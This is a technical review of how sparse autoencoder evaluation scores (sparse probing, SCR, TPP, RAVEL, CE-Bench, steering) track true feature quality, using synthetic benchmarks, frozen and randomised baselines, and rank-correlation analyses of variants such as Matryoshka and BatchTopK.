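Sparse probing scores reflect feature quality best. They track MCC more closely than they track F1, probably because the probe learns its own threshold and can ignore weak false activations. But they saturate on easy tasks. At k = 16, almost every trained SAE detects single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCCs range from 0.56 to 0.79. Combinations of features are harder to detect, so scores on them have more room to differ between SAEs. Saturation is less of a problem on real models, where scores at k = 1 are usually between 0.7 and 0.8.

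TPP at N = 10 is uncorrelated with MCC and has a strong negative correlation with F1. Its correlation with MCC is higher (+0.42) on tasks about rare features, which the SAEs are too small to learn individually. Chanin suspects that TPP depends on how an SAE mixes common and rare features.

The correlations pool SAEs with different L0s. In this data, F1 falls as L0 rises for four of the five variants, while on real models TPP tends to rise with L0. Differences in L0 alone could therefore produce much of the −0.69 correlation for TPP. Someone comparing variants needs to know whether SCR gives a higher score to the better of two SAEs with the same L0, and the pooled correlation of +0.65 doesn't show that it does.

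At large N, better SAEs get lower SCR scores. Part of the reason may be that ablating 500 latents removes 12% of a dictionary of 4,096, probably including features that the probe needs. In an SAE with 65,536 latents, 500 would be less than 1%.

At N = 10, SCR also ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin made the perfect SAE from the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 most common features. He doesn't explain the ranking, but a simplified calculation gives one possible reason. In this calculation, the wanted feature T and the unwanted feature S each have a strength of 4, and the biased probe adds them up. Its training inputs contain either both features, for a total of 8, or neither, for a total of 0, so its threshold is halfway, at 4.

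| Input | No ablation | All of S removed | Half of S removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and S | 8, correct | 4, borderline | 6, correct |
| T only | 4, borderline | 4, borderline | 4, borderline |
| S only | 4, borderline | 0, correct | 2, correct |
| Neither | 0, correct | 0, correct | 0, correct |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

The last row assumes that the probe gets borderline inputs right half the time. Removing S completely doesn't help, because it lowers the totals and leaves the threshold unchanged. An SAE that spreads S over too many latents removes only part of it and scores better. The effect must be weaker in Chanin's test, since the perfect SAE still beat 24 of the trained ones.

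Chanin repeated the test on three altered versions of the data, in which features fired more often, less often, or with more variable strength. The correlation between SCR at N = 10 and MCC ranged from −0.10 to +0.90, and he counts this instability as another failure. Sparse probing's correlation ranged from 0 to 1 on the same versions, but he attributes its low value to the shape of the MCC curve and not to a fault in the score. These results shouldn't count against either score, because each version had only five trained SAEs. With five, moving a single SAE from first place to last lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.

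### Scores that fall during training

A second test uses the four SAEs that Chanin trained on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens. He fitted a straight line to each score from 100 million tokens onwards. These are the slopes, in points of score per billion tokens:

| SAE | TPP, N = 10 | TPP, N = 50 | TPP, N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, k = 50 | +0.010 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| BatchTopK, k = 100 | +0.028 | −0.029 | −0.062 |
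| Matryoshka, k = 50 | +0.025 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| Matryoshka, k = 100 | +0.039 | −0.021 | −0.046 |

During training, TPP and SCR both fall for all four SAEs at N = 50 and above. At N = 10, TPP rises for all four, while SCR falls by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens for the two BatchTopK SAEs and stays almost flat (+0.005) for the Matryoshka SAE with a k of 50. Over the whole period, SCR at N = 10 falls by about 0.09 and 0.05 for the two BatchTopK SAEs, well above the reseed noise of about 0.01 that Chanin measured on other SAEs for the same layer. Sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL disentanglement all rise throughout training.

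Chanin argues that a score which gets worse with training must reflect something other than quality. That assumes training keeps improving the latents, which it may not. Training can also reward absorption, and if *Sparse but Wrong* estimates correctly, an L0 of 50 or 100 is low enough on this layer for training to pull latents away from the correct features. If absorption grew during training, we would expect SCR to fall for BatchTopK and hold steady for Matryoshka, as it did at N = 10. The slopes show that some scores improve with training and others don't, but not which scores are right.

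The two tests also give conflicting results for TPP. At N = 10, TPP improves with training but doesn't track MCC, and at N = 500 it tracks MCC but declines with training. SCR at N = 500 fails both tests.

Chanin recommends avoiding both TPP and SCR. That is good advice for TPP, and for SCR at N = 50 or more. The evidence on SCR is more mixed at small N, because at N = 10 it correlates with MCC about as strongly as sparse probing with one latent does. This affects the comparison of variants, since much of Matryoshka's reported advantage comes from SCR at N = 20. SCR still correlated positively with MCC at N = 20, but the result for the perfect SAE shows that one SAE can beat another on SCR without having better latents.

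### Shuffled decoders and random weights

A researcher can also test a score without knowing the true features, by giving it an SAE that ought to do badly. Chanin made two such SAEs from a public JumpReLU SAE with about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. In one he shuffled the decoder, so that each latent fired as before but added another latent's direction. In the other he replaced the weights with random ones and chose a single threshold that gave almost the same L0 as the original. He used a smaller version of the suite, so these numbers aren't comparable with his other results:

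| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder makes the SAE useless for editing activations. SCR, TPP and RAVEL all drop sharply, but the first three scores don't change, because they use only the encoder. So sae-probes, the most reliable score in the audit, can't reveal a fault that is obvious from SCR. This rarely matters for ordinary SAEs, whose encoder and decoder are trained together, but it would matter for a new variant that changed only the decoder.

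The random SAE scores about 0.74 on both probing tests, although it has learned nothing. Guessing would score about 0.5 on the original tasks, so random latents get roughly two-thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Probing picks the best few of 16,000 latents for each concept, and with that many to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. A sparse-probing score of 0.74 at k = 5 is therefore close to the lowest score we should expect, even from an SAE that has learned nothing. The baseline for automated interpretability is similarly high. The random SAE scores 0.694, which is about what a judge would get by always predicting that the latent doesn't fire.

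### SAEs with one half frozen

The team behind OrtSAE designed a harder test. Instead of randomising a finished SAE, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed one half of an SAE at random values and trained the rest. They compared three such baselines with fully trained SAEs:

- Frozen Decoder, where the decoder directions never change
- Soft-Frozen Decoder, where each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point
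- Frozen Encoder, where the encoder directions never change and the SAE learns only its thresholds and decoder

If a high score requires learned features, the fully trained SAEs should win easily. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Sparse probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
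|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretability and the Soft-Frozen SAE scored 0.88, in a single run with 200 latents each. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, and that current scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

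The word "match" overstates the result, because the abstract compares the trained SAEs with whichever baseline does best on each score. The Soft-Frozen Decoder matches them on RAVEL and the Frozen Decoder comes close on sparse probing with one latent, but no single baseline does both. Across two models, three layers and two variants, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three seeds, the lack of a significant difference in the rest is weak evidence that the trained SAEs and the baselines perform equally.

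RAVEL is also a poor test on two of the three layers, where scores are close to 0.5, the score an intervention with no effect would get. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509. The results on Llama-3-8B are similar, with 0.533 for the trained SAE.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has the form

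$$d = 0.8\, d_{\text{start}} + 0.6\, d_{\text{learned}}$$

where $d_{\text{learned}}$ can be any direction perpendicular to $d_{\text{start}}$. A latent can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but by "within reach" they mean a similarity of 0.8 or more. The calculation doesn't rule out partial matches.

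The paper also reports results with tighter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, the learned part can contribute at most 0.31, and explained variance fell to 0.691. Sparse probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and RAVEL from 0.728 to 0.681. This is better evidence for the paper's conclusion than the main experiment is, at least for RAVEL.

Sparse probing and automated interpretability use only the encoder, which both decoder baselines train normally, so the Frozen Encoder is the fairest baseline for these two scores. It does clearly worse than a trained SAE. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability. Its sparse probing score of 0.638 is close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from single coordinates of the residual stream, without an SAE. A trained SAE scores about 0.07 or 0.08 higher than either baseline, which is a real difference but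 a small range in which to rank seven variants.

These experiments show that a good score on probing, automated interpretability or RAVEL isn't proof of good features. But none of them includes absorption, SCR or TPP, or tests Matryoshka on a real model, so they provide little evidence about whether Matryoshka's lead on the other scores reflects better features.

Researchers can randomise the language model instead of the SAE. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Korznikov and colleagues, found that SAEs produce apparently interpretable features even from untrained transformer language models with random weights. Such features must come from the input text or the network's structure, since the model has learned nothing.

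### Two rankings on the same data

The true features in SynthSAEBench also make it possible to rank the variants without any SAEBench score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each variant with five seeds at each L0 and found that Matryoshka had the best MCC and the best F1. Its F1 peaked at about 0.88, compared with an average of 0.97 for probes trained with labels. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were close to each other and behind Matryoshka. Matryoshka reconstructed the activations poorly, as it does on real models. Its MCC and F1 results are the most direct evidence that its lead on SAEBench reflects better latents.

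Korznikov and colleagues ran four variants on the same benchmark and got a different order:

| Variant | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

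The two papers conflict about Matryoshka, which comes first in one and last in the other, but not about TopK, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't train a plain TopK SAE.

The measure of recovery is probably part of the explanation. Korznikov and colleagues take each true feature's similarity with its closest latent and average over the features. In the earlier example with two latents, this gives (0.9 + 0.3) / 2, or 0.6, instead of 0.55, because latent 1 is the closest latent to both features. More importantly, the average includes rare features that a small SAE has no room for.

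The SAEs must also have had different sizes. Korznikov and colleagues don't give the dictionary size for this run, but it can't have been 4,096. With 16,384 features, each of the 4,096 latents would have to represent four features on average. A direction shared equally among four perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.5 with each, so the average recovery couldn't be much higher than 0.5. TopK reached 0.825, which requires a far larger dictionary.

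A wider dictionary could change the ranking. With 4,096 latents, every variant has too few and must mix features. With room for most of the features, an ordinary SAE could in principle learn them separately, while Matryoshka's short prefixes would still have to act as narrow dictionaries. The nested loss should then help less and do more harm. Neither paper tests this by varying the width.

Training details differ too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's settings for artificial data and gave Matryoshka a new loss for reviving dead latents, computed separately for each prefix. This loss improved Matryoshka's results, especially at low L0. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own simpler experiment. Their BatchTopK SAEs explain 10 percentage points less variance than their TopK SAEs at k = 20, whereas on real models the two usually reconstruct about equally well.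 Either something about their data favours TopK, or the BatchTopK SAEs trained badly. In that case, the Matryoshka SAEs may have had the same problem, since they normally use BatchTopK's selection rule.

The simpler experiment packed 3,200 independent features into 100 dimensions and gave each SAE exactly the right width and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them with a similarity above 0.8, and BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. When some were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three variants recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common features. In this second case, all four variants explained about 71% of the variance.

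TopK shows no such advantage on real models, where its frozen baselines again came close to the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues therefore regard TopK's success as an artefact of the simplified data. They may well be right, but if so, any ranking from artificial data is open to the same doubt, including the one that puts Matryoshka first.

### How Matching Pursuit reconstructs without finding features

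Matching Pursuit SAEs have the best reconstruction in SynthSAEBench but a poor MCC and F1. They have no separate encoder. Instead, they choose latents one at a time. Starting from the activation, $r_0 = x$, each step picks the latent whose direction has the largest projection onto what is left, and subtracts that projection:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (w \cdot r_t)\, w$$

where $w$ is the chosen direction, with length 1. After $k$ steps, the reconstruction is everything that the SAE has subtracted. An ordinary encoder chooses all its latents from the original activation, so it can't adapt later choices to the error that earlier ones leave behind.

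This makes it easy to reduce the error with irrelevant latents. If the chosen direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the remainder, one step shrinks the squared error by a fixed proportion:

$$\|r_{t+1}\|^2 = \|r_t\|^2 (1 - \cos^2\theta)$$

Suppose the SAE has already found every feature in the input that it has learned, and the remainder comes from features it never learned. Some latent will still overlap with the remainder by chance. If the cosine similarity is 0.1, each extra step removes 1% of the squared error, and ten steps remove about 10%. In a more crowded space, where the best chance overlap might be 0.25, each step removes about 6%, and ten steps remove nearly half. These steps reduce the error by activating latents whose features are absent from the input.

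Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of crowding by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the features the same. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. As overlap increased, every variant except Matching Pursuit explained less of the variance, as one would expect from a harder problem. The Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, but their MCC and F1 fell. On a real model, a researcher would have seen only the better reconstruction.

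### What artificial data leaves out

Every feature in SynthSAEBench is a single fixed direction. Some concepts in real models may not work that way, and no one knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies go. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore present the benchmark as a minimum requirement. An SAE that fails on these simple features is unlikely to succeed on a language model, though passing does not guarantee success there.

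Rankings can depend on these unknown settings. Matryoshka kept its lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the frequency of the features and the depth of the trees. But when they made the strength of each feature vary much more from one activation to the next, ReLU had the best MCC. They don't know why, or which setting is closer to a real model.

Using SynthSAEBench to judge SAEBench is also somewhat circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their data is realistic partly because it reproduces known results, including Matryoshka's lead on SAEBench. If SAEBench's scores are unreliable, agreement with them is weaker evidence that the data is realistic. Matryoshka's recovery of the true features still counts in its favour, but the tree-shaped data contains the kind of structure that its nested loss was meant to handle.

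The trees in SynthSAEBench would also suit a test of the absorption score, which the audit left out. That score should detect a parent latent that stops firing when a child appears.

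## Whether rankings hold on other tasks and models

Few people want an SAE in order to classify biographies or product reviews. A lead on SAEBench is useful to them only if it carries over to other settings of the same score, to other scores and language models, and finally to tasks that SAEBench doesn't contain. Researchers usually measure such agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which for four SAEs is

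$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{4} d_i^2$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the positions of SAE $i$ in the two rankings. Suppose one score orders four SAEs A, B, C, D and another orders them A, C, D, B. The differences are 0, 2, 1 and 1, so the sum of squares is 6 and the correlation is 0.4. Both scores agree on the best SAE, but the second-best on one is the worst on the other.

### The same score at another setting

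On SCR and TPP, the differences between the seven variants hold for ablation budgets of 5 to 50 latents but not at 500. Karvonen and colleagues base this on charts and give no rank correlation. The change at 500 matters mainly to people who ablate latents automatically, since nobody would read 500 latents for one concept.

The number of latents in a sparse probe (k) also affects comparisons. Karvonen and colleagues found that the advantage of SAEs over principal component analysis grows substantially between k = 1 and k = 5. They suggest that SAEs may be especially good at capturing concepts that need several latents.

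Those seven variants differ a lot from one another. Chanin tested much more similar SAEs, trained with the four Matryoshka settings that draw one to four prefix widths per training step. Their rankings on sparse probing at k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4. SCR at N = 100 had correlations between −0.2 and −0.4 with several other scores, including SCR at N = 2, 10 and 500.

With only four SAEs, a correlation of −0.4 is weak evidence of what Chanin calls a stark contradiction. Of the 24 possible orders, 9 give −0.4 or lower, so two unrelated rankings would disagree at least this much 38% of the time. He also calculated the correlations from only one of his three training seeds. The result still counts against sparse probing, because two settings of the same test should agree closely.

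Seed noise can't be the whole explanation either. Both settings were tested on the same four trained SAEs, so if a lucky seed had produced a generally better SAE, it should have done well at both. More likely, the seed affects scores at the two settings differently, because at k = 10 the probe can combine several latents if training happened to split a concept among them.

### Other SAEBench scores

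Chanin calculated the same correlation for every pair of scores whose signal was at least as large as its noise, and averaged the results:

| SAEs compared | Scores | Pairs of scores | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each at k = 50 and 100 | 30 | 435 | +0.44 |
| Four settings of Matryoshka | 17 | 136 | +0.08 |

He concludes that SAEBench ranks SAEs reliably only when they are obviously different. Even +0.44 is modest, about the same as in the example where the second-best SAE becomes the worst. It may also overstate how well different kinds of score agree on which variant is better, because the scores include several settings of the same test, which often agree with each other. Two of the four SAEs also have twice the k of the others, so some of the agreement could come from the difference in sparsity.

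Mean squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity and the share of live latents all rank the four Matryoshka settings in the same order, which may account for about half of the lower average correlation. If all four measures are among the 17 scores, their six pairings each have a correlation of 1 and together contribute 6 / 136, or about 0.04, to the average. The remaining pairs would also average about 0.04. Someone tuning a variant in small steps could therefore pick almost any of the settings by choosing which score to look at.

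The way a score averages over latents could also change a ranking. SAEBench's automated interpretability score gives every sampled latent the same weight, although some latents contribute far more to the reconstruction than others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measure this with dominance, a latent's share of the total activation on an input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

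Here $f_i(x)$ is how strongly latent $i$ fires. Across hundreds of SAEs, including those from SAEBench, the ten latents that fire most often account for a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input, and for more than 30% in some SAEs. Zhang and Wang also found that the most dominant latents are systematically less interpretable and more redundant.

A made-up example shows how this could reverse a ranking. Both SAEs have thousands of latents:

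| | Share of activation from the top ten latents | Interpretability of the top ten | Interpretability of the rest | Equal weights | Weighted by activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 30% | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| SAE B | 8% | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

SAE A ranks higher if every latent counts equally, because ten latents hardly affect an average over thousands, but SAE B ranks higher if latents are weighted by their activation. The weighted average is more relevant to someone tracing which latents drive a model's output. Dominance also tends to be higher in SAEs with a lower L0, so the choice of weights could matter most for the sparse SAEs that people usually compare.

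### Other language models

Matryoshka leads on SCR on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M, a small model. Several SAEBench scores showed different patterns on Pythia, though reconstruction trends stayed the same. Karvonen and colleagues think a model this small probably represents spelling, professions and demographic traits less robustly than the labelled tests require, so they focus on Gemma.

This explanation is plausible, but Karvonen and colleagues don't test it directly. The team's 2024 accuracies for SCR's biased probe on professors and nurses allow a rough check. If $c$ is the probe's accuracy on the half of the balanced set where gender and profession point to the same answer, then

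$$A_{\text{gender}} + A_{\text{profession}} = c + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which gives $c = 0.99$ for Pythia-70M (from 0.77 and 0.72) and $c = 1.00$ for Gemma-2-2B (from 0.64 and 0.86). Even Pythia-70M, which is smaller than Pythia-160M, therefore separates the two groups almost perfectly. When the labels conflict, its probe follows gender 55% of the time and profession 45%, compared with 28% and 72% for Gemma's. So profession may well be weaker relative to gender in the small model, as the explanation requires, but it isn't missing.

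Public SAEs for other models provide a second check. These are averages over Chanin's five evaluations of each SAE:

| SAE | sae-probes, k = 5 | Sparse probing, k = 1 | SCR, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 32,000 latents | 0.724 | 0.700 | 0.231 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents | 0.806 | 0.756 | 0.410 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents | 0.800 | 0.722 | 0.349 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.182 |

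GPT-2 Small, which is about the size of Pythia-160M, has the lowest scores on both probing tests. This fits the idea that small models represent the concepts less well. But GPT-2 Small has a higher SCR score than Llama-3.1-8B, which is more than 60 times as large. The SAEs also differ in training and width, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of model size.

Matryoshka can also lead when SCR scores are low. In the OrtSAE paper, every variant had a low SCR score on Llama-3-8B, but Matryoshka's was still nearly twice BatchTopK's. Matryoshka therefore leads on two larger models but not on one small one. That pattern fits the explanation, but other differences between the models could also produce it. Pythia-160M's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so an SAE with 65,536 latents has 85 latents per dimension, compared with 28 on Gemma-2-2B. The same L0 may also be too high for one model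 and too low for the other.

Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by training Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes, with the same number of latents per dimension. If weakly represented concepts are the cause, Matryoshka's lead should be larger in models where probes on the residual stream can better separate gender from profession.

Comparisons across models have to rely on the order of the variants, because the scores can mislead. Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on a fully trained Pythia-1B and on a version with its initial random weights. The SAEs for the trained model scored much better on sparse probing and SCR, but those for the random model had higher TPP scores. They advise against reading much into this, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. A probe on the residual stream reached 94% with the trained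 model and 84% with the random one, which means that a probe can get much of what the labelled tasks require from the text before the model has learned anything.

### Other layers

There is less evidence on whether the order changes between layers of the same model. Matryoshka led on SCR and absorption at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in the SAEBench results, and again at layer 20 in the OrtSAE paper. This is good evidence for Matryoshka's lead, but not for the order of the middle-ranked variants.

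Some scores are barely useful at late layers. At layer 19, trained SAEs score only slightly better on RAVEL than an intervention that changes nothing, and unlearning scores are near zero, so a ranking on either score there would be mostly noise. The Gemma Scope results can't show whether SAE variants rank differently at different layers, because all of those SAEs are JumpReLU.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

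*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the source of the 113 sae-probes datasets, tested classifiers built on SAE latents. According to Chanin's summary, they did worse than plain logistic regression when training data was scarce, when labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. This result doesn't concern how SAE variants rank against each other.

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues released in 2025, tests steering, which means changing a model's activations during text generation to push the text towards a concept. Steering with SAE latents did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. It also did worse than adding a difference-in-means direction, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results that year on a safety-related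 probing task.

These findings compare SAEs with simpler methods. If logistic regression scores 0.92 and two SAE variants score 0.85 and 0.80, both variants do worse than logistic regression, but the first is still better than the second. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench results, Matryoshka had the best F1 of any variant but still scored below probes trained with labels.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks. They keep these tasks so that the suite covers diverse criteria. That is reasonable, but scoring best among SAEs on such a task is not a reason to use that SAE for it, because someone with labelled examples would use the simpler method.

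### Whether interpretability scores predict steering

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with higher SAEBench interpretability scores also steered language models better. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, covering five variants (BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK), six L0s from about 50 to 820, and three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B).

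To steer with latent $f$, they add its decoder direction $v_f$ to the activation:

$$x^{\text{steer}} = x + \alpha\, m_f\, v_f$$

where $m_f$ sets the scale, for example the latent's largest activation, and $\alpha$ is the strength. For each SAE, they randomly chose 100 latents, tried six strengths on five instructions, and tested the best strength on five others. Following AxBench, a language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single zero makes the whole score zero.

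Wang and colleagues use Kendall's coefficient to measure how closely SAE rankings on interpretability and steering agree. If a share $p$ of SAE pairs have the same order on both scores and there are no ties, the coefficient is $2p - 1$. Across all 90 SAEs it was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On Gemma-2-2B alone, the coefficient was 0.218, or about 61% of pairs, and was not statistically significant.

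The agreement depended on L0. The last column uses the steering gain, the percentage by which the score improved when Wang and colleagues selected latents that steer well:

| L0 | Interpretability and steering | Interpretability and steering gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Only the 0.54, for sparse SAEs, is statistically significant, and it doesn't show that variants rank in the same order on interpretability and steering. Each row pools five variants on three language models, for 15 SAEs and 105 pairs, and only 30 of those pairs compare two variants on the same model. If SAEs for Qwen scored higher on both interpretability and steering than SAEs for Gemma, the coefficient would be positive even if the variants were in random order within each model. Someone choosing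 a variant needs the coefficient for the five variants on one model at one L0, which the paper doesn't report.

The steering scores are also very low, averaging between 0.133 and 0.171 out of 2 before any selection of latents. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, the harmonic mean of three ratings of 1. If the average is over individual responses, at most 13% to 17% of them can have scored above zero. With only 500 test responses per SAE, differences between SAEs must be noisy. Noise pulls rank correlations towards zero, so the true agreement could be stronger than 0.298.

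Wang and colleagues suspected that most latents simply can't steer. They therefore amplified one latent at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. Choosing latents with large changes in either direction raised the average steering scores:

| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
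| Selected by an earlier method | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They tried several groups of latents and kept the best one for each SAE, so the improvement may be smaller on new concepts. Still, steering scores at least doubled on all three models without any change to the SAEs. Of the five variants, BatchTopK had the most consistent large improvement across models.

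According to the abstract, the correlation between interpretability and usefulness disappears after this selection. But the reported coefficient of −0.069 is for the steering gain, not the steering score after selection. Suppose selection raises SAE A's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and SAE B's from 0.20 to 0.40. B steers better both before and after, but A has the larger relative gain, 200% compared with 100%. If B is also more interpretable, interpretability correctly predicts which SAE steers better but correlates negatively with the gain. A fair test would correlate interpretability with the steering scores after selection.

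### CE-Bench

CE-Bench also ranks variants, but it isn't a fully independent check on SAEBench. In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) wanted to measure interpretability without paying for a language model to judge latents. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects, with each pair describing its subject in opposite ways. In one pair, the first story is about a computer that solves every problem at lightning speed, and the second is about a useless device that can't add two numbers.

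The benchmark averages each latent's activation over each story, which gives two vectors, $V_1$ and $V_2$. It then calculates two scores:

$$C = \max |V_1 - V_2|, \qquad I = \max |(V_1 + V_2) - I_{\text{avg}}|$$

$I_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all story pairs. $C$ is high if some latent responds very differently to the two stories, and $I$ is high if some latent responds unusually strongly or weakly to this subject. The final score is $C + I - \alpha S$, where $S$ measures how many latents are active.

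Gulko and colleagues' description of the calculation is not entirely clear. They write that they rescale the differences with min-max normalisation before taking the maximum. If they did this within each vector, the largest value would always be 1, but their worked example has a $C$ of 109.27. Taking the maximum also makes each score depend on a single latent. A dictionary of 65,000 latents is more likely to contain an extreme one than a dictionary of 4,000, which may partly explain why wider SAEs score higher.

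Gulko and colleagues tested 36 SAEs with about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. TopK and P-anneal scored highest, ahead of ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK. But P-anneal is second from last on SAEBench's loss recovered, another case where the order changes with the measure. The study left out Matryoshka because it had no SAEBench interpretability scores for comparison.

They report a rank correlation of 0.71 between CE-Bench and SAEBench's automated interpretability score. They chose the weight $\alpha$ to make this agreement as high as possible, and don't describe a separate set of SAEs for testing it:

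| Formula | Rank correlation with SAEBench | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| $C + I$ | 0.55 | 70% |
| $C + I - S$ | 0.68 | 76% |
| $C + I - 0.25S$ | 0.71 | 77% |

Overfitting is probably small with only one weight to choose and 48 SAEs, but the sparsity term is a bigger problem. Automated interpretability tends to be better at a low L0, so subtracting $S$ would bring the two rankings closer even if the stories contained no information about the latents. Gulko and colleagues don't report how well $S$ alone predicts the SAEBench scores or compare the two rankings among SAEs with the same L0, so the 0.71 could be mostly due to sparsity. The 0.55 without that term is better evidence that the stories measure something related to interpretability, although $C$ and $I$ may also depend on L0.

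Neither CE-Bench nor the steering study includes Matryoshka, the variant with the most SAEBench wins, so they can't show whether it keeps its lead on tasks outside SAEBench. The most direct test would be to tune each variant on one group of tasks and rank the tuned variants on another. A search of papers published since October 2025 found no study that does this.

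## What happens when variants are tuned on the suite

Tuning against the suite means training several versions of an SAE, keeping the one with the best SAEBench scores, and reporting those same scores as evidence that it is better. SAEBench's makers encourage the first two steps. The last one is the problem, because the winning score can be high for reasons that have little to do with better features in general:

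- Luck: the chosen run happened to score above its true level.
- A flaw in the score: the chosen setting raises the score without improving the latents.
- A narrow gain: the latents are better, but only for the concepts in the tests.

Authors have many opportunities for all three. Suppose someone trains a new variant at SAEBench's six L0 targets and three dictionary sizes, which makes 18 SAEs. Chanin reports 34 scores for each SAE in his Matryoshka panel, counting most values of k and N separately. At 34 scores per SAE, the author would have 612 scores, any of which could go in an abstract. The author also chooses when to stop training, which rival variants to include, and how carefully to train them. Many of the 612 scores rise and fall together, so the author has far fewer than 612 independent chances of a win, but still has many.

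### Picking a lucky run

Suppose a researcher tries 12 settings that make no difference at all, so that the 12 SAEs are equally good. Their scores still differ because of noise, and the researcher keeps the highest. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ scores is on average $c_n \sigma$ above the true level. For SCR at N = 10, the reseed standard deviation is about 0.008, which gives:

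| SAEs tried | $c_n$ | Expected gain in SCR from luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.010 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.018 |

A gain of 0.013 is almost as large as OrtSAE's 0.014 lead over BatchTopK on Gemma. Selection could therefore produce a lead of about that size, but this isn't evidence that anyone selected the OrtSAE run this way.

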